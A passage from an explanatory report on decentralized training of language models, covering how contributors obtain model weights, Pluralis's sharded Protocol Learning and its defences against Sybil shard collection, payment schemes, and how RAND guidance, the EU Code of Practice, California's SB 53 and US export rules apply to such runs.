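2. Inference workers, which anybody could contribute without approval, downloaded the new version and used it to attempt mathematics and programming tasks.
3. The workers returned their attempts, along with a compact fingerprint of the calculations inside the model.
4. Validators checked the fingerprints, and the training machines used the accepted attempts to compute the next version.

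The fingerprints allowed Prime Intellect to accept work from strangers, because a worker who used a smaller or different model would produce the wrong fingerprints. But the check also requires workers to have exactly the right weights, so every honest worker has a copy of the model being trained, which works against secrecy.

At 16 bits per weight, one version is 64 gigabytes and takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. A worker who saved each download would have had a record of the model's improvement, including the final versions. That did no harm in INTELLECT-2, because Alibaba had already published the starting model and Prime Intellect released the result. But a company that finished a secret model this way would be sending workers the weights it meant to keep secret.

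The company could give the workers an older version and keep the newest to itself. Reinforcement learning tolerates some delay, and INTELLECT-2 trained on attempts from slightly outdated weights because its machines didn't wait for one another. But the delay can't be long, because the current model learns less from a much weaker model's attempts. So the workers would always have a model only a few steps behind the company's, and each step usually changes the model only a little.

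## Who pays for a model that contributors can copy, and would splitting it help?

Contributors to a training run buy or rent GPUs and pay for electricity. If the organizer doesn't cover these costs, contributors might earn the money back from people who pay to use the finished model. Pluralis Research argues that this can't work when every contributor has a copy, and it has built its business on training models in pieces instead.

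### The case that copying prevents repayment

The company's founder sets out the argument in two essays. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* that programmers who write open-source software mostly donate their time, while people who train a large AI model also spend money on computing. Volunteers will therefore probably never supply enough computing for the largest runs, so contributors need a return. That return has to come from the model's users, who will pay the contributors only if they can't get the same model elsewhere for less.

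Suppose contributors spent $780,000 on training, the estimated cost of Covenant-72B at rental prices. Suppose also that the model costs $1 per million tokens to run and that customers will use 1 trillion tokens. To recover the training cost, the contributors must charge $1.78 per million tokens. Someone who copied the weights has no training cost to recover and can charge $1.10. If the contributors match that price and keep every customer, they recover only $100,000.

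The running cost and amount of use are invented, but the copier's advantage doesn't depend on them. Long (2025) adds in *A Third Path* that a copier can compress the model to run it more cheaply, or use it privately without selling anything. A model that contributors can copy lacks what economists call excludability, the ability to deny a product to people who don't pay for it.

Long also considers paying contributors with grants, as with BLOOM, an open model that about 1,000 researchers designed together and whose final training run took 117 days and cost about €3 million. He objects that grant-givers can dictate what researchers train, and that a grant pays for one run instead of a continuing series. He also rejects a fixed payment for each unit of computation, because the organizer would need a lot of money before starting, small payments across borders are slow and expensive, and contributors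 would have no reason to care whether the model was any good.

Pluralis has a financial interest in this conclusion. By March 2025 it had raised $7.6 million from investors, and it planned to attract contributors by offering them part-ownership of models they couldn't copy. Even so, copying makes it hard to charge for a model, but the claim that no other source of money would work is more doubtful.

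The argument in the 2025 essay is also a problem for Pluralis's own plan. Long compares AI models to kerosene, which became cheap and uniform while Standard Oil kept a monopoly by controlling distribution. He expects that if AI models become interchangeable, people will mostly use the ones already built into large technology companies' products. A model that belongs to its contributors would face the same competition, and keeping its weights secret would let them charge for it but wouldn't bring them customers.

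### Payment that doesn't depend on secrecy

Most projects that train models over the internet, including INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and CrowdGPT, publish the weights or intend to, so they lose nothing when a contributor copies the model. Lidin and colleagues hope that open participation will become the usual way to train large models. Organizers with this aim only have to settle who pays for the training.

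INTELLECT-1 relied on computing time lent by 30 companies and individuals. These sponsors may want publicity, experience with the method or a free model to build on, and none of these requires secret weights. But the run was small, using at most 112 GPUs at once.

Covenant AI paid its contributors in the Bittensor network's tokens, which are units of digital currency, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads. Gauntlet, the system that scored contributors' updates, determined how many tokens each contributor received. Sarfi and colleagues report that these rewards depended purely on analysis of the contributors' compressed pseudo-gradients. A contributor therefore earned the same whether or not they kept a copy of the model or anyone paid to use it.

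Gauntlet also avoids some of the problems Long saw with direct payment. He was writing before Lidin and colleagues published the system in 2025. Gauntlet pays for updates that improve the model, not for computation itself, so contributors gain nothing by sending random numbers and have a reason to improve their hardware and software. The network can issue new tokens as rewards, so the organizer doesn't need all the money in advance, and the network can send the tokens across borders without a bank.

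Participants still have to pay for electricity in ordinary money, so somebody has to buy their tokens. If the buyers expect the network to earn money by selling access to its models, Long's argument applies to them, since anyone could offer the same models more cheaply. If they value the tokens for other services or hope to resell them at a higher price, the payments can continue without revenue from the model, but only while the buyers remain interested. Bittensor also caps the total number of tokens and issues new ones at a decreasing rate, so the token price would have to rise to keep rewards at the same value.

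There is little evidence about whether token payments can sustain training over the long term. They attracted participants to train a model with 1.2 billion weights, and then Covenant-72B, which took roughly three months and drew more competing nodes than Gauntlet needed. That run used about 260,000 GPU-hours, so tokens can pay for training of that size at least once. Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours, roughly 120 times as many, to train the largest Llama 3 model, though on an older chip. Neither Gauntlet run shows whether token buyers would support training on Meta's scale, or one large run after another.

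### Owning a model that nobody can download

Pluralis calls its alternative Protocol Learning. Participants train the model in pieces and later run it in pieces for paying customers, so that in principle nobody ever needs the complete weights. Long describes how the money would flow:

1. The network checks each participant's work and gives them a share of the model in return.
2. A customer who wants to use the model buys a credential, a digital ticket that works once.
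3. When the customer uses it, the network takes it back and issues a new one to the trainers.
4. The trainers sell the new credential and earn money again.

Work done early in a run would earn a larger share, because nobody yet knows whether the model will be good. Long suggests making the share proportional to the model's loss at the time, so an hour of work at a loss of 8 would earn as much as 3.2 hours at a loss of 2.5. The model's designers could earn their share by training alone, at their own expense, for the first part of the run before asking others to join.

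This design gives contributors a reason to want a useful model and doesn't require the designers to raise much money. But the shares are worthless without customers, so contributors take a risk that Gauntlet's participants can avoid by selling their tokens immediately.

One objection is that a model nobody can download isn't open source. Long responds that open code and training data matter more than the weights for understanding a model's behaviour, and that they protect users against a secretly poisoned model. This only partly answers the objection. A researcher could inspect the code and data, but would have to repeat the whole training run to get weights to study. A customer couldn't adapt the model on their own computer or keep using it if the network shut down.

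### What Pluralis has trained

Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* lists three public runs of its training system and an earlier version of it. The ratios in the last column follow from the other figures. For comparison, Covenant-72B had about 15 tokens of training text per weight.

| Run | Date | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 5 |
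| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | About 500 billion | 58 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 5 |

The company's page lists 531.8 billion tokens for the middle run, while Avraham and colleagues report 500 billion. The lower figure fits their other numbers, since 60,000 steps of about 8.4 million tokens come to about 503 billion.

Pluralis-8B ran for 40 days. Its contributors brought 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs such as the RTX 4090 and 5090, and the team thanks 176 operators. At most about 60 contributed machines took part at once. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 404 never got in, mostly because the run was full.

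This queue is evidence that people will contribute to a small run, but it is barely relevant to Long's claim about large ones. All the machines together, including the company's own, had the theoretical computing power of about 40 H100s, whereas Meta used 16,384 to train Llama 3.

The run's measure of quality was training loss, which ended at 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compared the run with a model of the same design that they trained in a conventional cluster. The cluster model's loss was slightly lower over its 27,000 steps, less than half the length of the internet run. Both models used the same compression, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines and connections but not of the compression. The team tested an improved form of the compression separately on a model of about 1 billion weights, and its loss curve matched a central reference run for about 10,000 steps. These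 results suggest that models train normally with this method. They don't show how useful the finished model would be to paying customers, which wasn't the aim of the run.

Pluralis-13B was a test of new software that lets machines send their results directly to the next stage, instead of through the coordinating programs that Pluralis-8B used. Pluralis Research does not list the number of participants or a measure of quality for this run. The model was trained on only 5 tokens per weight, too few for it to compete with others of its size.

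The Pluralis-8B run kept the complete weights from the contributors, but the organizer, Pluralis, could have assembled them at any time. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possessed the full weights. Yet Pluralis ran every machine in the first and last stages and four machines in each of the five middle stages. Its machines also saved the checkpoints from which new contributors loaded their part of the model. If Pluralis had sold access, the contributors would have had to trust it to share the money. The published account describes contribution scores and a ranking but no sales of access, so the run tested the training method, not the repayment scheme.

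DiLoCoX-107B is much larger, but it is even weaker evidence about keeping weights from strangers. Researchers at the blockchain company 0G Labs and at China Mobile trained the 107-billion-weight model in 2025. They split it into stages and used a DiLoCo-type method to combine the work of several replicas. The developers appear to have controlled all the nodes and limited the connections to 1 gigabit per second to imitate a slow network. If so, nobody outside the project received even part of the model.

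### Collecting the stages one at a time

Giving each contributor only one stage protects the model poorly if the same person can come back and receive another. In the Pluralis-8B run, 106 of the 208 internet addresses admitted were admitted again later. If a returning contributor receives one of five stages at random each time, they need about 11 visits on average to see all five. They could save the weights on each visit and combine them afterwards.

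Pluralis's contributors could only join the middle stages, which contained 20 of the model's 32 layers, so even someone who patiently collected every piece available to them would have lacked the first six and last six layers. But that person could have trained the missing layers while leaving the others unchanged, possibly for much less than the cost of training a whole model. Pieces collected earlier also go out of date as training continues, which gives some protection early in a run, when the weights change quickly, but none once the model is finished and the network only runs it for customers.

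One person can also join under many names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Long and colleagues calculate the chance that such an attacker collects every stage. Let p be the attacker's share of all available machines, S the number of stages, R the number of copies of each stage, and T the number of times the network assigns machines to stages at random. The chance of getting at least one copy of every stage is

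[1 − (1 − p)^(R × T)]^S

Suppose an attacker controls 100 of 10,000 available machines, and the network needs 15 copies of each of seven stages. After 10 assignments, the attacker has a 17 per cent chance of having seen every stage. After 30, the chance is 93 per cent. A long run would involve many more than 30 assignments.

### Changing the shards

Pluralis's response is Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs), in which the network keeps changing the weights in every shard (a participant's part of the model) so that shards from different times don't fit together.

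The model with two weights, 2 and 3, outputs 6 for an input of 1. Suppose Alice holds the first weight and Bob holds the second. Alice's computer picks a random number, say 5, and shares it with Bob's. Her computer multiplies her weight by 5 to get 10, Bob's divides his by 5 to get 0.6, and both then delete the 5. The output is still 10 × 0.6 = 6.

An attacker who copied Alice's old weight of 2 and later gets Bob's new weight of 0.6 has a model that outputs 1.2 instead of 6. If Alice and Bob change their weights again, with the factor 0.5, the weights become 5 and 1.2, and the attacker's old 2 combined with Bob's 1.2 gives 2.4. To repair the model, the attacker needs the product of the two deleted factors, 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, because 2 × 2.5 × 1.2 = 6.

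In a language model, the weights are large tables of numbers called matrices, and so is the random factor T. If V is the last matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next, then

(V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = V × U

where T⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes T. For Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models the researchers tested, T has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million entries, so guessing it is hopeless. Language models also carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Because of this bypass, each stage has to match both of its neighbours, and an attacker needs all the stages from nearly the same time.

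"Nearly" matters because participants know the factor for a change they took part in. They can use it to convert a shard by one change, so an attacker can combine shards from three consecutive periods by converting them all to the middle one. For a particular set of three periods, the chance of holding every stage is

[1 − (1 − p)^(3 × R)]^S

The following table uses the two formulas to give the attacker's chance of success, in per cent, after different numbers of periods, again with 15 copies per stage. With a change every 30 seconds, 100,000 periods last about 35 days.

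| Attacker's share of machines | Stages | Shards | 30 periods | 1,000 periods | 100,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 7 | Fixed | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 per cent | 7 | Changing | 2 | 57 | 100 |
| 0.1 per cent | 7 | Changing | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.003 |
| 1 per cent | 20 | Changing | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.02 |

Changing the shards therefore protects the model well if the attacker has few machines or the model has many stages. With seven stages, an attacker with 1 per cent of the machines would eventually succeed. The formulas assume that the network reassigns machines at random in every period. Long and colleagues instead recommend keeping each machine in its stage and making newcomers wait for two changes before they start, which would make the attack harder than the table suggests.

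The changes don't protect against participants who cooperate. Shards from the same moment fit together, so seven people who hold the seven stages at one time can pool them. This is still harder than copying a data-parallel model, where one dishonest participant is enough. If 70 participants each hold the whole model and have an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 51 per cent. If the model is instead split into seven stages, with ten of those people holding each, the chance that every stage leaks is less than one in ten million. But people who agree to leak a model together aren't acting independently, and a buyer could approach one holder of each stage.

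### How well the protection works

The researchers first checked that the changes don't degrade the model. They applied 10,000 of them to two trained models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. At 32 bits per number, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. At 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable, so each machine has to keep a more precise copy on disk and apply the changes to it.

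They also trained small models with and without the changes. A model with 124 million weights had a final loss of 3.28 without them and 3.27 with them, and a larger version had 3.16 without them and 3.17 with them. Changing the shards every 100 training steps added 1.6 per cent to the training time and less than 1 per cent to memory use. When the finished model was answering questions and the shards changed every 30 seconds, the delay grew by about 3 per cent, traffic by 0.1 per cent and GPU memory use by 10 per cent.

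An attacker with a full set of mismatched shards could try to repair the model by training it further. Long and colleagues tested this on a model of 1 billion weights, treating each layer as a separate stage. The mismatched model was initially about as bad as a random one, with a perplexity above 60,000. Reducing the perplexity to 20 took at least 60 per cent of the computation needed to reach that level from scratch. If that share held for a model that cost $780,000 to train, the repair would cost about $470,000 or more. An attacker who could afford this might train their own model instead, though repair could save them up to 40 per cent. The result comes from one small model, and a better method might need less computation.

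An attacker could also take a shortcut and calculate the missing factor from the stage's outputs. In the example, Alice's stage turns an input of 1 into 2 at the start and into 5 after the two changes, so someone who sees both outputs can divide 5 by 2 to get 2.5. The same calculation works with matrices if the attacker sees enough outputs for the same text at both times. The researchers argue that an attacker couldn't easily arrange this and that the network can prevent it, but the defence depends on how the network assigns its work.

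The security analysis also assumes that most participants are honest, that no attacker controls more than a small share of the machines, and that the network has secure connections and a reliable way to check that participants have done their work. The researchers tested the system only by simulating it on a single machine, and they did not try to steal information through timing or other indirect signs.

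The method also restricts the choice of optimizer. AdamW's running average of squared gradients doesn't preserve the gradients' signs, so the network can't convert that average when it changes the shards. The researchers used Muon, which doesn't need it. Since Pluralis-8B used AdamW, that run can't have used UPMs in their published form, and its contributors' shards presumably stayed compatible except for changes from ordinary training.

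### What splitting costs

A machine that holds one stage has to exchange data for every batch, whereas a DiLoCo node can train alone for many minutes. In Pluralis-8B, the output of one stage for a single piece of text of 4,096 tokens was

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits

Sending this at 200 megabits per second would take over three seconds. The hundredfold compression reduced that to about 0.03 seconds, but the machines in the middle stages still typically spent 139 milliseconds waiting for data for every 276 milliseconds of computing. In the Covenant run, by comparison, nodes spent 70 seconds communicating in each round of about 21 minutes.

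The distance between machines also matters more. Machines with network delays under 20 milliseconds completed about 98 batches per minute, while those with delays of 60 to 80 milliseconds completed 58. Part of this difference arose because the nearby machines more often had data-centre GPUs. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits per second made no difference.

Every stage also depends on all the others. Suppose seven stages have 15 equal machines each, all working at full capacity, and five machines in one stage disconnect. That stage loses a third of its capacity, and the whole run slows by a third. In data-parallel training, losing five of the 105 machines would reduce the work by about 5 per cent. Training of Pluralis-8B slowed in this way around step 38,000, when one middle stage lost many machines.

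To protect against such losses, Pluralis kept more machines in the middle stages than it needed, and their GPUs were busy only 42 to 50 per cent of the time. The whole system processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of theoretical computing power as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. Processing the same number of tokens would therefore require buying about 1.6 times as much computing power, although contributors with idle GPUs may charge less for it.

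Avraham and colleagues expect the traffic problem to shrink with larger models. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the computation within them, so a machine needs half as much bandwidth for the same computation. But a larger model may need more stages, and each extra stage adds a trip over the network. Pluralis's largest public run had 13 billion weights, so the prediction is untested at the scale where Long says repayment matters most.

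Repayment also depends on running the finished model without reassembling it. Each new token has to pass through every stage in turn, with a network delay between stages. Long and colleagues cite earlier systems that ran a model of 70 billion weights this way at up to about 6 tokens per second, roughly reading speed. That may be enough for a chat, but reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. At that speed, 5,000 tokens would take about 14 minutes. A company with the whole model in one data centre can answer much faster, so the contributors would have to offer a better model or a lower price, and a lower price would leave less money to repay them.

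## What does the exposure mean for security practice and law?

Most advice and rules on protecting advanced AI models assume that the weights stay in a few guarded places under one organization's control. For example, OpenAI said in October 2023, according to VentureBeat, that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and that others could use its most capable models only through an interface it controlled. In the Covenant-72B run, by contrast, at least 70 participants held the weights, and the organizers may have known some of them only by a blockchain identity.

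### Security advice based on few copies

RAND (2024) groups its recommendations into five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system can probably resist. The recommendations are based on written sources and interviews with 32 security and AI experts. Level 1 protects against amateurs, and level 2 against most professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 adds criminal gangs and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 protects against most operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 protects against even the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND considers it unachievable at present.

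Keeping the number of copies of the weights small becomes important at level 2. RAND describes it as a prerequisite for many other forms of control, since an organization can monitor and restrict only the copies it knows about. The table compares some of the recommendations with a data-parallel run among strangers.

| Recommendation | Level | Data-parallel run among strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Only relevant employees have access to the weights | 1 | Every participant has access, and none need be an employee |
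| Weights never become ordinary files on arbitrary machines | 2 | Participants can save them as ordinary files |
| No readable weights travel over public channels | 2 | The organizer can encrypt the transfer, but the recipient can read the weights |
| Weights stay in a few centrally managed locations | 3 | Each participant manages at least one location |
| At most 20 people can copy the weights | 3 | Every participant can copy them |
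| Several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy | 3 | The software makes a copy for each newcomer |

For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests a secure server that limits its total output, for example to less than 1 per cent of the model's size per year. A newcomer to a data-parallel run downloads the whole model at once, which would take more than a hundred years under that limit. RAND also expects the size of leading models, which take up terabytes, to make theft easier to notice or prevent, but in a data-parallel run a transfer of that size is a normal part of joining.

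A small, permissioned run could protect the weights better. At level 3, suppliers who could access the weights must have security as good as the developer's own, and an organizer could demand the same of its participants. Each of INTELLECT-1's 30 providers would then have needed guarded premises, constant monitoring and a program for detecting disloyal staff. That might be realistic for a few cloud companies but not for individual supporters. Even with these measures, the run would break another level 3 recommendation, against giving any third-party service access to the weights.

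Some of the experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impractical. But RAND was advising AI companies, which can screen and dismiss their staff.

RAND's more recent *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes special buildings for running finished models, with restricted physical access and connections that carry data in only one direction. Such a building could protect an organizer's private improvements to a model, but not the base model that participants already had. RAND has also extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the ideas behind training methods. These are harder to protect than weights because more people know them and they are stored in more places. Participants in a data-parallel run usually receive the training software too, so the run can expose some of these ideas.

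RAND's advice conflicts with data-parallel training when the organizer wants to keep the model closed or hasn't yet decided. It isn't a criticism of runs that intend to publish their models, since RAND excludes models whose weights don't need protection and sees no value in securing individual copies of a public model.

### Safeguards that depend on controlling every copy

By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, participants already have copies of the model. Suppose an organizer tests the model each time the amount of computation doubles. The model passes at 8 × 10^24 operations, but at 1.6 × 10^25 it can give dangerous help with cyberattacks. A company that owns every machine can lock the later version away. The organizer could have kept it from participants only by stopping after the earlier test, which found nothing wrong.

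Tests during the run are still worthwhile, because they can prevent further training. But the organizer has to stop well before the model is likely to become dangerous.

Exposed weights also weaken staged access, in which a company offers a model first to selected testers, then to paying customers, and watches for misuse at each stage. The company can block a customer or withdraw the model from everyone. But participants with the weights can use the base model without these restrictions, and they usually have it before safety training begins.

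Governments may also want to shut down a model that is out of control or helping criminals. Kryś and colleagues argue that open weights alone don't make this impossible, because running a large model for many users takes specialized chips, most of which are in data centres where authorities can intervene. But data-parallel participants have the chips as well as the weights. Covenant-72B fits in the memory of one B200 GPU, and the organizers expected each participant to have eight.

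Stopping the organizer wouldn't necessarily end the training. Participants have the latest weights and the software, so a group of them could appoint a new coordinator and carry on. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully peer-to-peer network would leave no obvious person or place for authorities to act against. They say people who build decentralized AI recognize this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

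### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models can meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in other ways, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The people who led drafting of the code's safety and security chapter expected its rules to cover only 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

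A provider who signs the Code commits to protecting unreleased weights. The listed measures include:

- a secure register of all devices and locations that store the weights
- access controls, with an alert if anyone copies the weights to a device the provider doesn't manage
- encryption of the weights in storage and transport
- limits on who may enter data centres, with regular inspections
- background checks on employees and contractors who could obtain the weights.

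The Code has no separate rules for volunteer runs, so how it applies to them is open to interpretation. On a plain reading, an organizer could register every participant's machine in a permissioned run, but not the private copies of the weights. The organizer also doesn't manage these machines. Regular inspections would be impractical if the machines were in people's homes, and nobody can do background checks on anonymous participants.

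Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Confidential computing is the most plausible substitute, though it gives little protection against an owner who can open the machine. So a run among a few vetted data centres could probably comply, but a closed run among strangers could not.

The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition that reproduces the exemption in full). The commitment would therefore not require anyone to guard the weights of a model trained in a data-parallel run that exceeded 10^25 operations, if that model were weaker than the best public one.

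However, the exemption could end during training. A new model starts out worse than the public ones and may overtake them only near the end of the run. The Code lets providers introduce security measures gradually as a model's capabilities grow. This suits a company that can move its weights to a safer building, but an organizer can't move the copies on other people's disks.

The duty to protect the weights also ends when the provider publishes or securely deletes them. No one can confirm that every participant has deleted their copy, so publication is the more realistic option. An organizer who couldn't protect a powerful model could therefore end the security duty by publishing its weights. But the organizer would still have to assess the model's risks and decide whether to proceed, and would have to send the EU's AI Office a report before placing the model on the market.

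These duties would normally fall on the organizer, because under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines the coordinator of a group that develops a model together is usually its provider. The Code also requires signatories to tell the AI Office about information that changes the risk landscape, such as a technique that makes distributed training much more efficient or feasible. A large company that improved DiLoCo might therefore have to report the improvement, while a volunteer project below the threshold could use it without reporting anything.

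### American state laws and export rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

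A data-parallel run might be able to comply with this law. An organizer who deliberately sends the weights to participants has authorized that transfer, and the law doesn't prescribe a particular level of security. A leak by a participant would be an unauthorized transfer, so the developer would have to explain how it guards against leaks. It could describe contracts and approval procedures, but it would have little to say about safeguards for anonymous participants. An organizer that depends on volunteers is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue, so the framework requirement probably wouldn't apply.

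Smaller developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a report when they deploy it. The law doesn't count giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it as deployment. Sending weights to participants for training would probably be exempt, so developers might not publish the report until many outsiders already had the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on the largest developers.

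US export rules have treated published and private weights differently. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for allies. It did not cover published weights or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the main US controls as limits on advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

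The export regulations still treat public and privately shared technology differently. Technology that anyone can obtain and share without restriction usually falls outside the regulations, so an organizer can post a model on a public website. If the organizer instead sends the same weights privately to participants in other countries, those transfers are exports. INTELLECT-1, for example, used machines in five countries. Most such transfers would probably not need a licence today, but restrictions on embargoed countries and blacklisted organizations still apply. A permissioned run can check its participants, but on this reading a closed permissionless run couldn't show that it complied, because the organizer may not know who the participants are or where they live.

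### How close the runs are to the thresholds

A rough formula gives the computation for training a model of the usual kind. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight on the way forward and four on the way back. For Covenant-72B, this gives

6 × 72 billion weights × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations. Covenant-72B, whose results appeared in March 2026, is within that range. The table compares it with other runs and with two hypothetical ones. Epoch based one of these on the peak computing power of the volunteer project Folding@home and the other on the value of the equipment in the Bitcoin network.

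| Run | Operations | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with the California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 170 times below | 1,700 times below |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 times below | 210 times below |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10^22 | 390 times below | 3,900 times below |
| Hypothetical run on the scale of Folding@home | 2 × 10^25 | 2 times above | 5 times below |
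| Hypothetical run on the scale of Bitcoin | 3 × 10^27 | 300 times above | 30 times above |

Epoch AI calculated that the computation used in the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. If that growth continued, a run 21 times as large as Covenant-72B would come about a year after it, and a run above California's threshold less than two years after it. But Pluralis-8B and Pluralis-13B, both trained later in 2026, were much smaller than Covenant-72B, so these runs show no such growth. Epoch thinks decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, perhaps over three to six years, but doesn't expect them to catch up with the leading companies this decade.

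Crossing a compute threshold is also a weaker sign of quality for a DiLoCo model than for a conventional one. Using the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that training on eight nodes instead of one has the same effect on quality as reducing the computation by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued to 10,000 nodes, a run would need six times as much computation as conventional training, so a DiLoCo run with 10^25 operations would produce roughly the same quality as a conventional run with 1.7 × 10^24. Nobody has tested the estimate at that scale.

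The thresholds would be hard to enforce. Ansari points out that the EU and the US have relied on developers' own figures, with no independent way to check them. In a volunteer run, even the organizer may have only an approximate figure, as Covenant AI had for its training tokens.

Cloud companies could help detect large training runs, but each would see little of a run spread over machines with many owners. A 2023 US executive order called for companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and with internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. A node with eight B200 GPUs has less than a thousandth of that computing power, so its owner wouldn't have had to report it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

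Kryś and colleagues worry that a developer could exploit this gap by splitting a training run across several cloud providers, a practice they call compute structuring. Investigators might notice machines that regularly exchange large amounts of data, but INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for 38 minutes between exchanges, and a developer could make the intervals longer or less regular. Cloud providers would have to share information to recognize the pattern.

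### What the exposure adds

People disagree about whether this needs a response yet. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to help spread advanced capabilities, especially if companies that now publish their weights stop doing so. They recommend judging it by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. They think governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay far behind the best ones and society develops adequate defences.

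The current runs do well on that test, because anyone who wanted to misuse a model could download a stronger one than Covenant-72B or INTELLECT-1. The EU's exemption for models weaker than the best public one follows the same reasoning.

Kryś and colleagues also say that decentralized training could counter concentrated power and use private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, without the owners having to send it to a central developer. But large companies can adopt any better training method too, and would still have far more chips. And because a model can reproduce parts of its training data, participants who share the weights may also be sharing some private information.

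Exposure is most concerning because it takes away the organizer's choice not to release the model. RAND advises developers to base the release decision on whether a model's risks justify restricting access. In a data-parallel run among strangers, the organizer in effect makes that decision before training starts, when nobody can test the model. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the organizer can no longer withhold it.

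The exposure is a small loss for projects that always meant to publish their weights. The loss is also partly temporary, because a copied model gives its holders an advantage only until an equally capable public model appears. That could take much longer if the companies that publish the strongest models stopped doing so, a possibility Kryś and colleagues raise. A copier could also do great harm before then.

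An organizer who accepts strangers can reduce the risk by keeping the planned run well below the scale of the best public models. By the formula above, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, whose weights are public, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 80 times as many as Covenant-72B. Better data or methods could still produce a stronger model than the computation suggests, so the organizer would also need to test the model during the run. Regulators may have no practical way to enforce such a limit. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training limits the scale of models that regulation can affect, at least where enforcement relies on training being done in large data centres.
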